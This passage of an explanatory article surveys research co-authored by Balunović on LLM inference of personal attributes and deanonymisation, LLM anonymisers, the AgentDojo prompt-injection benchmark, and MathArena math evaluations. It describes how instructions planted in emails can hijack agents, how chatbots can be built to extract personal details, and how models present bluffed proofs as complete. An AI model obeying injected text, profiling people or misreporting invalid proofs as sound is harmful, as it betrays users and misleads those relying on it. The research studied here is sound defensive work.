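The choice of profiles matters more. Staab and colleagues took users from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, including forums for particular cities, professions and age groups. Even so, the labellers found an average of only 2.3 of the eight attributes per profile. The 85.5% is therefore the share of correct guesses among facts that a careful human could already deduce, not the share of a typical Reddit user's personal details that a model can work out. The researchers wanted realistic language and a wide range of attributes, which earlier datasets lacked, and their selection suits that purpose.

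Inferring personal details from text was also not new in 2023. Researchers had held competitions in it for a decade, and private investigators could do it by hand. Staab and colleagues accept this but argue that the danger is the scale. Older programs needed a large labelled dataset for each attribute, and human investigators are slow and expensive, whereas a general language model needs only a prompt. Their argument is convincing because GPT-4 did not have to outperform the labellers to make profiling thousands of people affordable.

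The researchers informed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing. *Beyond Memorization* appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and won a Privacy Papers for Policymakers Award from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Wang names Balunović and Staab among the winning authors at an event on Capitol Hill on 27 February 2024 (*AI Audits, Equity Awareness in Data Privacy Methods, and Facial Recognition Technologies*). Tech.co reported the researchers' concern that hackers and fraudsters could use such inferences to manipulate people (*AI Chatbots Already Know Everything About You, Like It or Not*).

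### Results with newer models

The team never released the Reddit profiles, to protect the people in them, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment. According to *SPARC* (2026), building suitable datasets has become a central challenge for the field. Many researchers now use invented profiles. One such dataset is *SynthPAI*, which Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues created at ETH Zurich without Balunović. It contains more than 7,800 comments written by language models playing fictional people.

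Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, reran the 2023 method with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got 88.7% on *SynthPAI*. They also tested it on 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in the tags beside their usernames. Even after they filtered out direct statements of the answer, the method got 92.1% right. This largely answers the objection about labels for these two attributes, because the users supplied the answers themselves. Khan and colleagues also found that the evidence is concentrated, since their own method typically based an inference on about 3% of a user's posts.

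Models can also use pictures. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that six models clearly outperformed humans on more than 500 synthetic profiles containing text and images, although other language models judged the answers.

An attacker can also put a name to the profile. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from descriptions without names or other direct identifiers. The agents correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. In a more realistic test, the agents apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted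 interviews. Lermen and colleagues agree with the 2023 study that the main change is the lower cost, since a skilled investigator would notice the same clues.

Chatbots can also ask questions that draw out clues to users' personal details. In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 chat with simulated users instructed not to reveal their details, because they considered it unethical to use real people. GPT-4 guessed the simulated users' location, age and sex correctly 59.2% of the time. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues later studied chatbots designed to extract personal information in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. Such chatbots can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information, according to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025).

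### Rewriting text to protect its author

People are poor at spotting clues that reveal personal information. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer from short texts, and the participants did little better than chance. Ordinary anonymisation software misses many of these clues too, because it masks only names, places, dates and similar items. In the 2023 study, Microsoft's tool removed every location it detected, but GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from 86% to 55%.

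*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), which Balunović also co-authored, uses the attack as part of a defence. One language model reads the text and infers whatever it can about the author. A second model uses these inferences to rewrite the passages that led to them, removing details or making them more general. The first model then attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats until that model can infer nothing more or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

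The researchers tested this on 426 of the Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 in both roles and also as the final attacker. It inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original texts and 66.3% from the versions masked by Microsoft's tool. After three rounds of rewriting it inferred 45.3%, and after five rounds 41.6%. Five rounds of rewriting without the attacker's inferences protected the Reddit users less well than two rounds with those inferences.

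Broad facts were the hardest to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the author's city in 1.3% of cases but the country in 46.1%. It also sometimes guessed correctly from a stereotype, for instance that someone writing about lipstick was a woman, even when the comment no longer referred directly to the author's sex. Removing that clue would mean changing the subject of the comment.

Rewriting comments also removes some of their meaning. Fifty people rated synthetic comments anonymised by either Microsoft's tool or GPT-4, on scales that the researchers converted to a range of 0 to 1.

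| Rating | Microsoft's tool | GPT-4, 1 round | GPT-4, 2 rounds | GPT-4, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Meaning preserved | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Usable in an online conversation | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The comments stayed readable, but each round moved them further from the originals. GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment per round. Sending comments to OpenAI for anonymisation is itself a privacy risk, which users can avoid by running an open model on their own hardware. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did almost as well as GPT-4.

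None of this guarantees protection the way a certificate does. Even if GPT-4 cannot identify a text's author, a stronger model or someone with background knowledge may, and comments that people anonymised in 2024 can now be analysed with much stronger models. Staab and colleagues call for research into formal guarantees, but note that these have proved difficult even for data in tables, which is far more regular than ordinary writing.

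## Testing AI agents and mathematical reasoning

Outsiders can turn AI agents against their own users, which is a different danger from people using language models to profile Reddit users. An agent reads emails, web pages and files and then acts, for instance by sending a message or paying a bill. Its language model receives both the user's request and this outside material as text, and has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. An attacker can therefore attempt a prompt injection by putting instructions in an email, hoping that the agent follows them.

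### Attacks on AI agents

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how well AI agents do their work and resist attacks. Balunović was the third of its six authors. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as obtaining a security code. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security tests.

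Ordinary program code scores the results. It compares the simulated mailbox or bank account before and after each test and checks whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. An earlier agent benchmark used a language model as the judge, which would be risky here because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Mid-2024 models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attackers reached their goal in under 25% of tests against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the data for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. Attacks also lowered most models' completion rate on users' tasks by 10 to 25 percentage points.

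Even an 8% success rate is high if an attacker can send many emails and needs only one to work. The attacks were generic, and someone who knows the defence can design a stronger attack. The researchers therefore built AgentDojo so that others can add new attacks and defences.

In April 2025 AgentDojo won $50,000 in SafeBench, a competition for benchmarks that help to measure or reduce risks from AI, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). The organisers wrote in the AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* that they received nearly a hundred entries and gave three of them equal first prizes.

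Detectors miss some injections. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, a 2024 workshop paper by Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, instead describes a way to limit what an agent can do once an injection has fooled it. Someone first writes security rules in a small, purpose-built language. A rule might forbid an agent that has read an outside web page from sending emails to strangers. Before each action, a program checks the agent's current state against the rules and raises an error if the action would break one. Any action that passes is formally guaranteed to break none of them.

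As with the fairness certificates, the guarantee is only as good as the rules. Forbidding actions that an agent should never take is easy, but stopping an attacker whose goal resembles the user's own request is harder. In one AgentDojo test, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris, so a rule against booking hotels would block the user's request as well as the attacker's.

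COMPL-AI, another 2024 project that Balunović worked on, tests language models against the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets broad requirements, such as robustness and non-discrimination, so the researchers translated these into technical requirements and chose benchmarks to measure how well models meet them.

### MathArena

Balunović's main project on evaluation is MathArena, a benchmark he created with Dekoninck, Petrov, Jovanović and Vechev. They published it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. MathArena addresses contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the test problems or their answers. Past competition problems and solutions are easy to find online, so a model may do well on an old exam by reproducing memorized answers.

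Some researchers keep their test problems secret, which prevents outsiders from checking the results. Writing new problems is also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors. Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, and their organisers already try to ensure that nobody has seen similar ones. Balunović and colleagues test models on these problems within hours or days of a competition, before a developer could realistically have trained on them. The MathArena leaderboard marks any model released after the competition.

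The 2025 version has 162 problems. Of these, 130 come from four competitions that ask only for a final answer. One is the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US olympiad, and the other three are harder contests run by universities. Another 12 problems come from the US olympiad and the IMO, which require proofs. The last 20 are from Project Euler, a website with problems that usually require some programming. The researchers left out well-known contests that models had already mastered.

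A language model can give different answers to the same question, so each model attempts every problem four times and receives the average score. The researchers use the settings recommended by each model's developer, without tuning them. For final-answer problems, a program converts the answer into an algebraic expression and checks whether it equals the correct one, so that 1/√2 and √2/2 count as the same answer. A language model also compares the answers, and a person reviews any case where it and the program disagree. These precautions are necessary because each problem in a contest of 30 is worth more than three percentage points.

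Proofs require human graders. Competitions usually do not publish their mark schemes, so the graders write their own, with partial credit for progress. Two experts then score each proof independently and explain their marks in writing.

### Evidence of contamination

To look for contamination, the researchers compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year, with their scores on AIME 2025. Because the 2025 exam might have been harder, they used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if a score of 80% put a person in the top 1% in 2024 and 75% did so in 2025, a model that scored 75% in 2025 should have scored about 80% on the 2024 exam.

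Many models did better than this on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. QwQ-Preview-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did about 40 points better. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. Contamination is the most likely explanation, since a flaw in the method of comparison should have affected both contests.

The researchers found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem online, so even new competitions are not entirely free of contamination. Most of these problems were easy and had little effect on the results.

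Contamination inflated the scores, but the models were also good at finding answers. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on the four final-answer contests of 2025. It scored 88.3% on HMMT, where the top 1% of human participants scored 66.8%. GPT-5 came out after these contests, so its scores are less reliable than those of earlier models, but the researchers had already found in February 2025 that models trained to reason step by step also did well on new competitions.

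A correct answer can still come from bad reasoning, and human grading is slow. *MathConstruct* (2025), with Balunović as first author, uses problems that require finding an object with certain properties, such as ten different positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to 1. A program can check any proposed answer, in this case by adding up the reciprocals.

### Proofs at the US olympiad

Models that excelled at giving final answers did badly when they had to write proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Balunović was one of the eight authors. The four judges who graded the proofs had each competed for their country at the IMO or reached the final stage of team selection. The researchers also asked three language models to grade the same proofs, giving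 them the mark scheme and a correct solution.

| Model | Human judges (out of 42) | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
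| Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The best model got 30% of the points, mostly on the two easiest problems. The seven weakest models wrote 168 solutions in total, and only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models presented all but two of their attempts, both by o3, as complete proofs. Most errors were in the logic, such as an unjustified step or a crucial claim dismissed as trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited theorems that the judges could not find, and did so in all four of its attempts at problem 6.

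Some of these habits probably come from training. A model rewarded only for its final answer can do well by spotting a pattern in small cases without proving it. In problem 5, QwQ correctly found that every even number satisfied the condition but answered only 2, apparently because it treated the problem as having a single number as its answer.

The judges graded five of the models, including the four with the highest scores, later than the others and could partly tell which model had written which proof. This might have influenced the marks, but it could hardly explain the gap between two points and eight or more.

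The automatic judges' scores were far too high. o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the human graders did. o4-mini was more accurate overall but tended to favour models from OpenAI, its developer, and gave o1-pro 12.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the human graders.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

Public models had improved only slightly by the IMO in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro led MathArena's first round with 13.3 points out of 42, or 32%. GPT-5, which the researchers added later, scored 16 points, or 38%. A bronze medal required 19 points.

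Even these scores depended on a selection procedure in which a model wrote 32 proofs for each answer, compared them in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. One judge looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this procedure. Running GPT-5 cost about $200 for 24 answers.

Within days of the first round, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores for unreleased models, OpenAI on 19 July and Google DeepMind the following Monday (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said its model worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Both models scored 35 points, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth,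 which only six of the 630 human contestants solved completely (*DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*).

The gap between 13 points and 35 probably exaggerates the difference in ability. The research organisation Epoch AI argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the first five problems were no harder than ones AI had already solved, while the sixth was among the hardest at any IMO since 2000. In its best attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved one of the five and earned substantial partial credit on two others. A somewhat more reliable model could turn partial credit into full marks on several problems at once.

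Results also depend on how a model is run. According to Epoch AI, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed to have reached gold-medal level with Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training, by changing only the procedure around the model. If that is right, MathArena's 32% was well below what the model could achieve. It is also hard to say how much computing power contributed to the two companies' results, because the IMO's president said it could not check how much they had used (Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*).

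### How much a small contest can measure

MathArena is limited by the small number of problems in its competitions, so Balunović and colleagues report margins of error. They put GPT-5's average on the four final-answer competitions at 91.3%, plus or minus 2.4 points. They also drew 100 answers per problem from several models and found that averages over four attempts varied little. Model rankings were similar across most of the competitions.

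These checks account for the randomness of a model's answers better than for the choice of problems. The margin of 2.4 points matches a calculation that treats all 520 answers, four to each of 130 problems, as independent. In practice, a model often succeeds or fails on all four attempts at a problem, and Petrov and colleagues saw models repeat the same wrong approach each time. If the four results always agreed, there would be only 130 independent results, and the margin would double to about 4.9 points. That margin would still separate GPT-5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 79.5%, but not from the models just below GPT-5. For the olympiads, which have six problems each, the researchers advise caution in comparing models with similar scores.

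The scores also depend on the graders' judgement. Myers argued in a forum discussion (Myers and Buzzard, 2025) that a proper comparison with human scores requires the mark schemes used for human contestants, which are not public. The MathArena researchers can answer only part of this objection by publishing the proofs and their graders' reasons, because MathArena's mark schemes may still be stricter or more lenient than the official ones.

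For two later contests, the 2025 Putnam, a US competition for undergraduates, and Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition, Dekoninck and colleagues submitted AI solutions to the official juries instead. Only the Putnam jury knew that AI had written them. They report that a DeepSeek model earned 86% on the Putnam, which would have placed it among the top three humans. This result is good evidence of progress without contamination, since the researchers used models that were available at the time of the contest.

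Automatic grading has also improved. For the 2026 US olympiad, language models proposed the grades, and people reviewed every solution and changed few of them. Seeing a proposed grade may have made the reviewers more likely to agree with it. Some models still graded poorly, including Claude Opus 4.6, which gave its own proofs 58.9% when the final grade was 47.0%.

### From olympiads to research

In 2025 Balunović and colleagues warned that models might master the final-answer contests by 2026, and they were right. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on the new editions of both AIME and HMMT, and 98% on the 2026 US olympiad. The best model released before the 2025 olympiad had scored just under 5% on it, according to Dekoninck and colleagues, although Petrov and colleagues also count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as released before the contest. GPT-5.5 came out about a month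 after the 2026 olympiad, so the problems could have been in its training data, but this is unlikely to explain much of the improvement, given the Putnam result a few months before.

Dekoninck and colleagues, whose 2026 paper Balunović did not co-author, responded by replacing the tests. They still maintain only Project Euler from the original competitions and problem sets. They now take many problems from recent research papers and regularly add new ones. In one set, models must give a result stated in a paper's abstract, such as a formula or number, and GPT-5.5 answered 74% correctly. Research-level tests may not stay difficult for long either, because AI systems have since settled well-known open problems.

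A second set tests whether models still claim to prove false statements. The researchers altered statements from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. In 72% of cases, GPT-5.5 identified the statement as false or reported that it had no proof. The next-best model did so in 38%, and many did so in less than 20%. Most models therefore still often gave invalid proofs, although they had become much better at writing correct ones.

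Although MathArena is small, Microsoft, Google, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have cited its results in reports or announcements about their models.

### Research aims

Beyond evaluation, Balunović wants language models to use formal solvers as tools in mathematics. Models have struggled with a related task, writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On a third set of research problems, which required such proofs, GPT-5.5 scored only 17%, even though it could run code and search Lean's libraries.

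Balunović writes on his homepage that he also hopes to build agents that combine informal reasoning, code and formal solvers in other sciences. He calls his work so far on formal guarantees for agents "initial".
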